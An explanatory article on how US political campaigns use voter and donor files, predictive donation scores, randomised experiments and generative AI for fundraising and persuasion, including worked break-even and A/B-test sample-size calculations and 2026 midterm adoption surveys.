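# Machine learning in political fundraising, donor targeting and campaign persuasion

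## How campaigns use data, predictive models and generative AI

Political campaigns have limited time and money, and most of the people they could contact will do the same thing whether or not they hear from the campaign. Campaigns in the United States therefore keep records on nearly every registered voter and all their donors, and they use statistical models to estimate who is worth emailing, calling or visiting. Since 2023 they have also used generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, to write fundraising appeals, make advertisements and, in a growing number of races, hold text-message conversations with voters.

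### Voter files and donor files

A voter file is a database of registered voters. The core data comes from state and local election offices, which record each person's name, address, age or date of birth, and which elections they voted in. Ballots are secret, so the file doesn't show who a person voted for, but about thirty states register voters by party. Parties and commercial vendors obtain these lists, clean them, and add phone numbers, email addresses and purchased consumer data. One row might describe a 58-year-old woman in Erie County, Pennsylvania, a registered Democrat who voted in the last three general elections but skips primaries, owns her home, and told a canvasser in September that drug prices worried her. The row usually also includes a model's estimates of how likely she is to favour a candidate or party, called a support score, and how likely she is to vote, called a turnout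 score.

A donor file records who gave, when, how much and in response to what. One woman's row might show three gifts of $25, the first after an email about a Supreme Court ruling, and a dozen later emails she never opened. A model can use this history to produce a donation score, which estimates how likely she is to give again or how much she will give. In federal elections, a small donor is someone whose gifts to a committee total $200 or less in an election cycle. The committee must publish the name of anyone who gives more than that.

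Campaigns get data and software from parties, vendors and fundraising platforms. National and state parties maintain a common voter file and let their candidates use it. Vendors sell data, scores and software to use them. NGP VAN, Catalist and TargetSmart serve Democrats, Data Trust and i360 serve Republicans, and L2 sells to both. The fundraising platforms, ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans, process card payments, save card details so that returning donors can give with one tap, and send the campaign a record of each gift. Newer firms specialise in particular steps. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) mentions Quiller, which is building an AI platform to cut the time campaigns spend on fundraising emails and texts, and DonorAtlas, which automates the collection of data on potential donors. Small campaigns seldom build their own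 models. They use scores from their party or a vendor and may never learn much about how those scores were produced.

### Scores and generated text

A predictive model is a formula fitted to past cases. Suppose a campaign emailed 10,000 people last year. Of the 2,000 who had given before, 160 (8%) gave again. Of the 8,000 who had never given, 80 (1%) did. A model that used only past giving would assign every past donor on this year's list a donation score of 8% and everyone else a score of 1%. Real models use dozens or hundreds of facts about each person, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weight on each fact until the scores match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The modeller then tests the formula on people left out of the fitting, because a formula that uses enough facts can match old data by accident. To produce support scores, campaigns usually poll a few thousand voters,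 fit a model to their answers, and apply it to the millions they did not poll.

A score predicts what a person will do, not how much contacting them will change what they do. A devoted supporter with a high donation score might have given without the email, in which case the email raised no extra money. The change a contact causes is called uplift, and campaigns need experiments to estimate it.

Developers train a large language model on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, then train it further to follow instructions. The resulting system can draft a fundraising email or answer a question about a candidate's tax plan, but it has no information about a particular voter or donor unless somebody supplies that person's record. A modeller can check a donation score against what people later gave. Generated text has no comparable right answer, so the campaign has to read it or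 test it on an audience. Campaigns can use a predictive model to choose recipients and a language model to help write the messages. Press reports and industry surveys tend to call both "AI", which makes adoption figures harder to interpret.

### From party databases to chatbots

Both parties built national voter databases in the early 2000s. Republicans had Voter Vault, while Democrats had DataMart for registered voters and a smaller system, Demzilla, for donors and volunteers. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 made this easier by requiring states to replace scattered county registration lists with a single computerised statewide list. In 2004 George W. Bush's re-election campaign joined consumer data to voter records, polled a sample of voters, and used the answers to sort other voters into groups that received different messages. This was an early large-scale case of microtargeting, choosing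 or tailoring a message for a small group or an individual based on what the campaign knows or predicts about them.

Online fundraising grew over the same years. Howard Dean's campaign for the 2004 Democratic nomination raised large sums from small online donations, ActBlue opened in 2004, and Barack Obama's 2008 campaign raised roughly half a billion dollars online. Obama's staff also scored individual voters in the contested states. In 2012 they ran randomised tests of fundraising emails and persuasion calls, then used the call results to model which voters might be persuaded. Republicans had no shared donation platform with reach comparable to ActBlue's until WinRed launched in 2019.

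Campaigns have not always described their use of technology accurately. Sanders and Schneier recall that in 2016 Donald Trump's campaign publicly scorned data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising and on the vendor Cambridge Analytica, which exploited voters' social media data.

Campaigns began using generative AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, became the first to use a conversational AI robocaller. Much of the early work was more routine. In a May 2024 Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), Democrats said they were using AI mainly to find and motivate voters and to identify deceptive content. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, claimed that AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising messages by a third in the 2024 cycle.

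### How to read an experiment

Suppose a campaign calls 5,000 people and they give more than the people it did not call. This is almost no evidence that the calls worked, because the campaign presumably called the people it expected to give. If a computer instead chooses at random whom to call, the two groups will be alike on average in everything that could affect giving, including things no database records, such as a recent job loss or a relative running for office. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the call or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

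In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see a message or hold a conversation, then ask them questions. The design is quick and cheap, and it can measure opinions that public records don't contain. But participants have agreed to give the message their attention, often for a fee, and they can say they intend to vote or give without doing so. A field experiment randomises contact in ordinary life, for instance on a campaign's own mailing list, where most people delete the message. It can measure actual donations, or turnout from election office records. Researchers still can't observe how individuals vote, so a field experiment on persuasion has to end with a survey, and the people who answer it may differ from those who don't.

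In a hypothetical field experiment, a campaign randomly splits 20,000 registered voters in half and texts one half. Turnout is 42% among those it texted and 40% among the rest. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, or 200 extra voters per 10,000 texts. In a press release, the campaign might call this a 5% increase, since 2 is 5% of 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 1,000 people in each half, the same 2-point difference would have an interval from about −2.3 to 6.3 points, and the campaign could not tell whether the text raised turnout, lowered it slightly or had no effect.

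### AI in the 2026 midterms

Several of the figures on AI adoption come from small samples. In May 2026, four newsletter writers and consultants, including Katie Harbath of Anchor Change and the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, surveyed campaign professionals online, publishing the results in June. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 68 people answered, in roughly equal shares from the two parties. People who answer a survey about AI from newsletters that cover campaign technology probably use it more than their colleagues do.

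Anchor Change reported that 63% of these respondents used AI daily and another 24% several times a week. The most common uses were internal tasks such as research (65%), news monitoring (64%) and drafting (59%). Only 22% used it for voter targeting and 18% for chatbots or automated replies to voters. A third worked without an AI policy. The targeting figure looks low for an industry that has scored voters for two decades. One likely reason is that staff who sort a list by a vendor's turnout score don't think of this as using AI, so the 22% probably understates how widely campaigns use predictive models.

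The party differences in this survey drew attention, but they appear to rest on small samples. In Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, 71% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used AI to draft emails, fundraising copy and speeches. The published percentages are consistent with groups of about 31 Republicans and 28 Democrats, or 22 people against 14. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about −3 to 45 points, so it includes zero. The interval for the gap in making ad creative (68% against 39%) narrowly excludes zero. Democrats were more likely to have a formal AI policy (32% against 10%) and to use AI for research (68% against 58%). They were also more likely to expect AI to be essential to staying competitive within one or two election cycles (86% against 65%).

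The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the industry's trade body, ran a larger survey of 213 of its members in March. Daily use of AI had risen from 34% in 2025 to 57%, according to AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). It rose from 28% to 49% among Democrats and from 44% to 64% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties was 16 points in 2025 and 15 in 2026. With fewer than a hundred respondents from each party, the confidence interval for the 2026 gap runs from roughly 1 to 29 points. Republicans very probably did use AI more, but a one-point change is far too small to show that the gap narrowed. Only 11% of the respondents worked in fundraising, so the survey is weak evidence about AI use in that field.

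The national committees took different approaches to AI. In April 2026, a spokesperson for the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, said it was using AI to create ads, analyse data and identify new small donors, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. Axios didn't report how many donors the committee found or how much money it raised this way, so the statement is evidence that the committee used AI but not that it got results. In *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* (Weigel, 2026), the committee's communications director said AI could save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work".

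The Democratic National Committee (DNC) barred its staff from using OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios that the committee allowed Gemini because it fitted their existing tools, and that staff use of AI had risen during the year under the new policy. Six months earlier, the DNC had promoted a set of AI and technology tools that included Matchbook, which predicts which voters are likely to switch party affiliation, according to Axios' *First look* (2025). The ban on ChatGPT and Claude did not apply to Democratic campaigns and consultants, and 82% of the Democrats in the Anchor Change survey used Claude.

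Investment in new tools had favoured the Democratic side. Sanders and Schneier compared the $50 million that Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund, had invested since 2017 with the single $50,000 investment that its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, had announced since 2022. The Republican lead in 2026 was in willingness to use AI, especially where voters could see it.

In advertising, that lead grew over the year. By late May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, 70% of them from Republican or conservative sponsors and 18% from Democratic or liberal ones (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September it had found 164, 80% Republican and 11% Democratic (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By October the count was 220, and the shares had barely changed,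 at 81% and 12% (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). The Republican share of the spending, however, had risen from 83% to 88% (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026, citing the same project). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the Republican share of the ads at 90%.

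Changes in how the project counted might explain part of the jump after May. Its own coders had only just started work then, and the early list relied largely on news reports, disclaimers and obvious deepfakes. All the totals are undercounts because an AI-made background or voiceover can go unnoticed.

Neither survey of professionals was repeated in the autumn, so it is less clear whether the gap also widened in work that voters do not see. Mesa (2026) concluded after the election, in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, that Democrats mostly used AI internally for drafts and data while their candidates publicly campaigned against the AI industry. Thirty-nine congressional candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, according to a Washington Post count cited in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Some Democrats used AI for more than drafts. The campaign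 of Ace Parsi, a House candidate in West Virginia, was using AI chatbots to text voters, although he had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local consent and told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), that he was "personally pretty against AI".

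## Ranking donors and setting the amount to ask for

Fundraisers use donation scores to decide whom to ask for money and how much to request. Charities make the same decisions and publish far more about their results than campaigns do, so much of the evidence on how well the scores work comes from charities.

### Building a donation score

The modeller first chooses an outcome to predict, such as a first gift, a repeat gift or a larger gift than before. A model that predicts one of these well can rank people badly for another. For example, a donor who gives $10 every month will almost certainly give again but is very unlikely to give $2,000. The outcome also needs a deadline, such as a gift within 60 days of the letter, because without one the modeller could never count anyone as having declined.

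Next, the modeller assembles the inputs. For past donors, the most useful are usually how recently, how often and how much they gave. For people who have never given, the modeller has to rely on weaker evidence, such as home values, estimated income, purchased consumer data and public records of gifts to other candidates (though US federal law bars campaigns from soliciting people whose names they took from federal contributor reports). Organisations can collect a lot of data on each person. The data-mining contest KDD-CUP-98 (1998) used records from a mailing by Paralyzed Veterans of America, a charity, with 481 fields per person, including two years of mailings and gifts, neighbourhood demographics, and interests such as gardening, fishing and boats.

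The size of a political donor's first gift helps to predict how often they will give. Ghosh and Schein (2026), in *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models*, studied 4.1 million people who gave to federal committees between January 2019 and election day in 2020. They used a type of model that retailers apply to customers, in which each person buys at some rate until they stop for good. They hid the later gifts of 200,000 donors and tried to predict them from the size of the first gift, the donor's state, and the donor's party, which they inferred from the use of ActBlue or WinRed. First gift and party improved predictions of how often people gave but did little to predict how long they would stay active, and state didn't help with either. On ActBlue, a small first gift suggested that the person would give regularly. On WinRed, the first gift didn't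 help much, possibly because the WinRed data left out gifts of $200 or less.

Logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a donation score, adds up points for each fact about a person and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the fitted model starts everyone at −4.6, adds 0.9 for a gift in the past year, and adds 0.25 for each gift on record. A woman with three gifts, the latest this spring, has a total of −2.95. The formula 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the total and e is about 2.718, converts this to a 5% chance of giving. Her chance would be 2% if all three gifts were more than a year old, and someone with no gifts on record would have a 1% chance.

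Boosted trees are a common alternative to logistic regression. The first tree sorts people with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they gave in the past year and whether they gave more than $50. Each later tree corrects some of the remaining errors, and the final score is the sum of the outputs of hundreds of trees. Boosted trees can pick up combinations of factors that a simple logistic regression misses, such as when a small first gift predicts frequent giving on one platform but not on another.

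The modeller then checks the predictions on later data. For example, a model fitted to the 2022 cycle could score everyone on the list using only what the campaign knew by January 2024, and the modeller would compare those scores with who gave that year. The cut-off date matters because giving itself adds information to a donor's record. *A Machine Learning Approach to Fundraising Success in Higher Education* (Ye, 2017), a thesis, gives the example of a field that counts the donor-appreciation events a person has signed up for. This field separates donors from non-donors very well, but only because people become eligible for the events by giving. Everyone who has never given has a zero, so a model that relied on it would find hardly any new prospects.

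A model can rank people correctly and still get their probabilities wrong. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 1,000 people with a score of 3% will give, and the other scores will match actual giving rates too. A model can achieve this with little information about each person. *Donor Retention in Online Crowdfunding Communities* (2015) predicted whether people would donate again to DonorsChoose.org, where donors fund classroom projects, using only what was known from their first donation. The logistic regression was well calibrated except at the extremes, where there were few cases to check.

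### Deciding whom to ask

After sorting the list by score, the campaign has to decide how far down to ask. The basic rule is to ask someone when the probability of a gift times its expected size exceeds the cost of asking. If a letter costs $0.80 and the average gift is $40, the break-even probability is 0.80/40, or 2%.

Suppose a campaign has 100,000 prospects, of whom 1.5% would respond. Writing to all of them would cost $80,000 and raise $60,000, a loss of $20,000. But a useful model puts many of the likely givers near the top:

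| Prospects, by score | Response | Gifts | Raised | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 4.5% | 450 | $18,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Second tenth | 2.8% | 280 | $11,200 | $8,000 | $3,200 |
| Third tenth | 2.1% | 210 | $8,400 | $8,000 | $400 |
| Other seven tenths | 0.8% | 560 | $22,400 | $56,000 | −$33,600 |

A campaign that stops after the third tenth earns $13,600. It's easy to mail too many letters, because the campaign can stay profitable overall long after the extra letters have started losing money. If the fourth tenth responded at 1.5%, those letters would lose $2,000, but the campaign would still earn $11,600. Even the third tenth might lose money. If its 2.1% response rate came from a test mailing of 10,000 letters, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.8% to 2.4%, or from a loss of about $700 to a profit of about $1,500.

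The table uses an average gift of $40 for every group, but the people most likely to respond often give less. Paralyzed Veterans of America had seen this among its own donors and was concerned that a model of response alone would select people who gave very little and drop the larger donors. Entrants in the 1998 contest therefore had to predict how many dollars each person would give. The test list had 96,367 lapsed donors, who had last given 13 to 24 months before the mailing. About 5.1% of them had responded, with an average gift of about $15.60, and each letter had cost $0.68. The organisers calculated the profit each entrant would have made by writing only to people with a predicted gift above $0.68.

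Mailing the whole list would have earned $10,560, according to competition results in KDnuggets (1998), an industry newsletter. The winning entry selected 56,330 people and earned $14,712, or 39% more. *4.5 Prediction*, a later analysis of the same data, says the winner used a logistic regression followed by a linear regression, with different inputs for each. Nine of the 21 entries earned less than mailing everyone would have, and one of those lost money. A campaign that buys scores could also earn less than it would by mailing everyone, and it wouldn't know unless it compared the two.

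The charity was writing to people who had given before, and political prospects can respond at much lower rates. In *Competition and Cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, Augenblick and Cunha (2012) sent solicitations to 10,000 potential political donors. When the letter did not mention other people's gifts, 0.78% of recipients gave. The rate was 1.08% when it mentioned past giving by members of the recipient's own party, and 1.45% when it mentioned giving by the other party. All three rates are below the 2% break-even rate in the example. At $0.80 a letter, the average gift would have to be about $103 to cover costs at the lowest rate and $55 at the highest.

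The cost in the rule depends on how the campaign contacts people. An additional email costs almost nothing, so the rule implies emailing everyone, unless the campaign also counts the future gifts it loses when annoyed people unsubscribe. A candidate's time on the phone is scarce, so it makes sense to reserve it for people who might give a lot. Campaigns may also accept a loss on a first letter because they expect new donors to give again. Campaigns can check this expectation against their own records, which is important because 40% of the federal donors that Ghosh and Schein studied gave on only one day in the whole period.

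### Setting the amount

Vendors usually score the likely size of a gift separately from its probability. NGP VAN, a Democratic vendor, gives two scores to every contact a client uploads, according to its *Political Donor Research* (2023). "Likely to Donate" estimates the chance of a gift, and "Giving Potential" estimates how much the person could give. The company develops the scores from aggregated, anonymised data on its clients' fundraising and does not use federal contributor reports. For each score, it sorts contacts into the top 10%, the next 30%, the middle 40% and the bottom 20%.

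The software then combines the two scores into a "Suggested Fundraising Effort", which runs from "$" for people with low likelihood and capacity to "$$$$" for people with high likelihood and capacity. NGP VAN recommends that candidates phone people with high ratings or invite them to events, and that campaigns contact the others less personally, such as by email. This leads candidates to spend more of their time talking to people with money. The software also produces lists of prospects who have never given to the campaign, donors from the last cycle who haven't yet given in this one, and donors from this cycle who can legally give more.

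These bands are relative because NGP VAN normalises the scores for each committee. The same person could be in the top 10% for a school board candidate and the middle 40% for a senator. A tenth of every list is in the top 10%, even if nobody on the list is likely to give, so a campaign can't use a band directly in the break-even calculation. It would first have to write to a random sample from each band and count the gifts.

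The company advertises the scores as a guide to the right amount to request, but its published descriptions include no formula for turning a band into dollars and no accuracy figures. In principle, a campaign can compare the expected return from different requests. Suppose that among people with a similar history, 6% would give $25 if asked for that amount, 2% would give $100, and 0.5% would give $250. The three requests would raise $1.50, $2.00 and $1.25 per person asked. Asking for $100 raises the most money immediately, but asking for $25 brings in three times as many donors, whom the campaign can ask again later.

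Those percentages are hard to get from a donor file, which records only what people gave when asked for amounts that earlier fundraisers chose. A man who has given $25 five times might have given $100 if asked. A model fitted to his history will predict another $25, the campaign will ask for $25, and his next gift will seem to confirm the prediction. The campaign has to randomly vary the amount it requests to learn what he and people like him would give.

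### How accurate the scores are

There is very little public evidence on how well donation models work in politics. One of the few experiments to use such a model was run during New York City's 2013 elections. In *Encouraging Small Donor Contributions*, Green, Krasno and colleagues (2015) built a model that used registration and campaign finance records to predict how likely each voter was to give, and kept those whose chances were above average. They then picked some of these people at random and sent each person one of four versions of a nonpartisan message encouraging them to donate to any candidate they liked. Two versions mentioned that the city matches small donations with public funds. The researchers measured actual donations, using the disclosures that candidates file with the city's Campaign Finance Board.

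Only one of the four messages increased donations, and it mentioned policy in generic terms. The reminder about matching funds had no effect, although matching multiplies the value of a gift to the candidate. The one positive result could be a fluke. If none of the messages worked and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing to, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%.

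The experiment is much weaker evidence about the forecasting model, because Green and colleagues wrote only to people with above-average forecasts. To test whether the model had selected better prospects, they would also have had to write to people with low forecasts and compare how the two groups responded.

Charity studies test prediction more directly. Ye trained three kinds of model on records of people who had given to the University of Victoria in Canada or refused to. The final test used 2,495 people who had never given before 2015. That year 458 of them made a first gift, while the rest turned down a caller from the university. By asking only the 40% with the highest scores, the university could have reached more than 85% of the new donors. If a campaign's model did equally well in the earlier mailing example, letters to the 40,000 people with the highest scores would bring in 1,275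 of the 1,500 gifts and earn $19,000.

The model behind that 85% figure was much better at ruling people out than at picking the best prospects. At its default setting, it selected 138 people, of whom 56 (41%) gave. But of the 998 people in the top 40% of the list, at least 389 (39%) were donors. A university with time for only 138 calls would have done about as well by choosing names at random from the top 40%.

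High accuracy figures for predicting major donors should also be read with care. Lee, Sathyamurthi and Hobbs (2024), in *Predicting Major Donor Prospects Using Machine Learning*, tested 11 algorithms on data from eight fundraising institutions and reported accuracy of about 92% for the best models. Major donors are rare. One religious institution had 1,856 of them and 64,843 other donors, so a model that predicted no major donors at all would have been right 97% of the time. The researchers made the two groups equal in size by creating synthetic major donors. By their description, they did this before splitting the data into training and test sets. If so, some test cases closely resembled people in the training data, and the 92% is probably too high.

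Lee and colleagues also treated the models' false positives as the useful output, because fundraisers want to meet people who resemble major donors but haven't yet made a major gift. This is a sensible way to use such a model, but a prospect list should be judged by how many people on it later make a large gift, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure that.

Results are likely to be worse in a campaign, for several reasons. In the Victoria test, 18% of the pool gave, twelve times the rate in the mailing example, partly because the pool contained only people who had given or explicitly refused. Most people on a campaign's list do neither. Universities also know about their graduates' degrees, events and family ties, and can ask every year for decades. Many campaigns exist for less than two years, and their donors are reacting to a particular opponent or recent bad news. Major gifts make up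 about 80% of donations to university foundations but matter less to candidates, since a candidate for Congress in 2026 could accept no more than $3,500 per election from one person. A super PAC has no such limit, so its fundraising is closer to a charity's.

### How donation scores go wrong

A model can only learn from people who were asked to give. Everyone in the 1998 contest data had first given to Paralyzed Veterans of America after an appeal that came with a free item such as address labels, so a model could not learn from the data about people who dislike that kind of appeal. In politics, this problem can reinforce itself. Suppose a candidate has only phoned lawyers and doctors. The donor file will contain no gifts from bus drivers, the model will give them low scores, and the campaign will continue not to ask them. One warning sign is a steady flow of unsolicited online gifts from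 people with low scores. The campaign can reduce the problem by sending a small share of its letters to people chosen at random, regardless of their scores, and including the results when it next fits the model.

Scores also go out of date. Ghosh and Schein found that nearly 30% of federal donors gave in irregular bursts that followed the political calendar. Among ActBlue donors whose giving centred on the week of Super Tuesday in 2020, 69% gave in this way. On WinRed the share reached about 60% around the 30 June reporting deadline and the Fourth of July. A model fitted to weeks like these will overestimate giving in a quiet month of an off year. The ranking may stay reasonably accurate even if the probabilities become wrong. If people with a score of 3% are responding at 1.8%, a campaign that needs a 2% response to break even is losing money on letters that the scores appeared to justify,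 and it needs to refit the model or at least scale the scores down.

Ignoring uplift may be the costliest mistake, and it is hard to spot because the mailing looks like a success. In the worked example, 4.5% of the top tenth gave after receiving a letter. If 3% would have given online in the same weeks without it, the letter caused only 150 gifts, worth $6,000, and cost $8,000 to send. If only 0.5% of the second tenth would have given without a letter, the letter caused 230 gifts there and made a profit of $1,200. The campaign would then have done better to skip the top tenth and write to the second. It can check by leaving a random part of the top tenth off the mailing and comparing what the two parts give.

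Experiments outside politics suggest that this happens in practice. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analysed reminders to more than 53,000 college students to renew their financial aid. Targeting students with a middling chance of renewing on their own worked best, and targeting those with the lowest chance was a mistake. For *Optimal Targeting in Fundraising* (2021), Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues ran a field experiment with a charity that could send people a gift to encourage donations. They used it to estimate whose donations would exceed the cost of the solicitation. Among past donors, choosing recipients this way raised substantially more, after costs, than sending the gift to everyone or to no one. But Cagala and colleagues concluded that the charity should not target people who had been asked before but had never given.

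## Writing and testing fundraising appeals with AI

A presidential campaign may have more than 20 people writing fundraising emails. Digiday described a candidate for mayor of Bowling Green, Kentucky, who had one volunteer and used the AI platform Quiller to write these emails faster. Language models clearly save time on drafting, but it is much harder to tell whether they help appeals raise more money, because so few recipients donate.

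### From the brief to the final mailing

An appeal starts with a brief that sets out the reason for writing, the facts the email can use, the amount to ask for and any deadline. Staff give the language model this brief and a selection of past emails, preferably with the results of each, and ask for several drafts, which they then edit. A model can invent a quotation, get a bill number wrong, or add a false deadline or a matching offer that doesn't exist. If the campaign then tests the drafts by counting only gifts, one with a false deadline or offer may win.

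A House candidate with 100,000 email addresses and two edited versions of an appeal could compare them in an A/B test. The campaign's email software would pick 20,000 addresses at random, send version A to half and version B to the other half at the same time, and wait several hours. The campaign would then send the more successful version to the remaining 80,000. Staff should decide beforehand what to count and when to stop, or they may end the test when their favourite happens to be ahead.

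Campaigns ran tests like this long before language models, mostly on subject lines, requested amounts and the position of the donate button. They seldom wrote different emails for different people. Mummalaneni, Wang and Isaac (2024), in *Email Campaigns That Suit the Candidate*, interviewed three people who had worked on digital outreach for presidential campaigns. All three described sending nearly the same text to the whole list, usually changing only the recipient's name and the suggested amount. One recalled that Obama's 2012 campaign briefly sent emails on different topics to different people, and that donations fell. Another, Elizabeth Warren's former digital director, said most teams were too small to write so many versions. AI makes it possible for small teams to write them. But campaigns often build their lists from purchases and swaps, so they know little about many of the people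 on them, and a language model can't supply the missing information.

Some practitioners also use AI to plan the tests. The Center for Digital Action, which publishes advice on digital campaigning, suggests uploading past results and the brief, asking the AI to find patterns and propose new tests, running those tests in the email platform, and feeding the results back in. If the results mostly reflect chance rather than real differences between emails, the AI will find meaningless patterns and the next drafts will copy them.

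### How many recipients a test needs

M+R (2025), a consultancy that publishes fundraising benchmarks for charities, calculates a response rate by dividing the number of people who took the requested action by the number of messages delivered. If version A of an appeal has a response rate of 0.10%, or one gift per 1,000 emails, and version B has a rate of 0.12%, version B's rate is 20% higher, a worthwhile gain for a fundraiser.

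To plan a test that can detect this, the campaign has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. The usual choice is a 5% significance level and 80% power. At the 5% level, a test of two equally good emails will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. With 80% power, a test will detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. The number of recipients needed for each version is then approximately

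n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

where a and b are the two response rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With a = 0.0010 and b = 0.0012, n is about 431,000, so the campaign needs 862,000 recipients for the two versions together.

The test needs so many recipients because gifts are rare. Among 431,000 recipients, version A would bring in about 431 gifts and version B about 517, a gap of 86. Across repeated tests, chance would make that gap vary with a standard deviation of about 31 gifts. The expected gap is therefore 2.8 standard deviations, just large enough for the measured gap to exceed the 1.96 standard deviations needed for significance in four out of five tests.

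Larger differences and more common outcomes need far fewer people:

| What the campaign counts | Version A | Version B | Recipients per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 0.10% | 0.12% | 431,000 |
| Gifts | 0.10% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| Gifts | 0.10% | 0.20% | 23,500 |
| Clicks | 1.0% | 1.2% | 43,000 |
| Opens | 20% | 24% | 1,700 |

Opens are a poor way to judge a fundraising email, though campaigns may be tempted to use them or clicks instead of donations. Some mail programs load the hidden image that records an open even if nobody reads the message, and an alarming subject line can get people to open an email they then delete. Counting dollars instead of gifts usually makes results less reliable, since a single $500 gift can decide a small test.

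With 10,000 people per version, the House candidate's test would bring in about 10 gifts for A and 12 for B. The worse email would get more gifts about 30% of the time, and the test would have less than a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. A significant result would take something like 18 gifts against 8, which would make an email that is really 20% better look more than twice as good. The few small tests that reach significance will therefore greatly exaggerate the effect.

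It still makes sense to send the leading version to everyone else. If the campaign breaks ties with a coin toss, it would pick the better email about 66% of the time, compared with 50% without a test. The better email would bring in 16 more gifts from the remaining 80,000 people, so testing would add about 2.6 gifts on average, or roughly $80 if the average gift is $30. That may justify spending a few minutes on a second draft, but the test result doesn't support a rule about what donors like.

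Drafting with AI also makes it easy to test many versions at once, which increases the risk of mistaking luck for a better email. If a campaign sent ten equally good emails to 10,000 people each and they averaged 10 gifts per email, the best would bring in about 15, or 50% more than average, through luck alone. A small campaign can learn more by testing the same question in many emails, such as whether to mention the opponent in the first line, and combining the results.

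### Tests that campaigns have run

The progressive group Tech for Campaigns was one of the first organisations to compare AI-assisted fundraising emails with ordinary ones. According to Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising*, it began on 26 July 2023 by sending a staff-written email and one drafted with Google's Bard across 16 campaigns. Between 25 September and 7 November, it sent 25 emails, each in a staff-written and a ChatGPT-assisted version, across four campaigns for the Virginia House of Delegates. A person reviewed and edited every AI-assisted email. The Bard email raised 3.5 times as many dollars per hour of work as the staff-written one, and the ChatGPT-assisted emails raised 4.4 times as many as their staff-written versions.

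These figures divide the money raised by staff time, so they can rise even if donors give no more. Suppose a staff-written email takes three hours and raises $600, or $200 an hour. If an AI-assisted email takes 51 minutes and also raises $600, it raises about $700 an hour, 3.5 times as much, but the campaign's income is the same. The ratio would also be 3.5 if the AI-assisted email took 43 minutes and raised only $500. With staff time at $40 an hour, the campaign would then save about $91 in labour but lose $100 in donations.

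If the AI-assisted emails raised as much as the others, the results imply that AI cut working time by 71% in the first round and 77% in the second. Axios doesn't report how much each version raised or how many people received it. The Virginia design sensibly tested one question across 25 emails. Even so, if each of the four campaigns had 5,000 addresses and split them in half, the series would have delivered 250,000 emails per version, many of them to the same people. That is too few to reliably detect a 20% difference in response.

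Tech for Campaigns' *2024 INITIAL impact report* says that AI cut the group's drafting time by an average of 34% in the 2024 cycle and that the AI-assisted drafts maintained open, click and donation rates across multiple campaigns and states. This newer comparison used the group's own Learning Engine, which draws on six years of its data. At equal donations, a 34% saving would raise dollars per drafting hour by a factor of only about 1.5. The earlier ratios may have been higher because they counted other work besides drafting, or because the first tests overstated the tools' benefit. The report gives no donation rates or list sizes, and a test of ordinary size could easily miss a 20% fall in giving. The time saving is better supported than the claim about donation rates, and it appears to be the latest finding that a campaign organisation has published from a direct comparison.

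Campaigns can use the saved time to contact voters or to send more email. Two fundraisers interviewed for Campaigns & Elections' *Donor Fatigue Is Real* (2026) recommended sending better emails rather than more, because donors had become sceptical about where their money was going. In Campaigns & Elections' *Can AI Help Fundraisers Create Deeper Connections With Donors?*, executives at Quiller and at Grassroots Analytics, which bought it, said the technology would let campaigns send less frequent, more personalised appeals. But campaigns have an incentive to send more, because an extra email brings in gifts that day, while the loss of donors it drives away shows up only in later months, after a typical A/B test has ended.

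### What wording brings in money

Mummalaneni, Wang and Isaac studied past emails, without running an experiment, to find which features of an email affect giving. They used 764 emails that 19 candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination sent between 25 May and 26 June 2019. The news site FiveThirtyEight had collected them by joining every candidate's mailing list. The researchers matched the emails to donation records, including small gifts made through ActBlue, and calculated how much each candidate raised in each state on each day.

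A dictionary program first scored each email on 42 psychological categories, such as negative emotion. The researchers then reduced these scores to 14 traits using principal component analysis, which combines measures that tend to rise and fall together. They gave the traits names such as empathy, vulnerability and solicitation. They then used a regression to relate each candidate's daily donations to the traits of the emails sent that day and on the two days before. The regression compared a candidate's donations in a state with the same candidate's donations there on other days, and adjusted for anything that affected donations to all the candidates on a given day.

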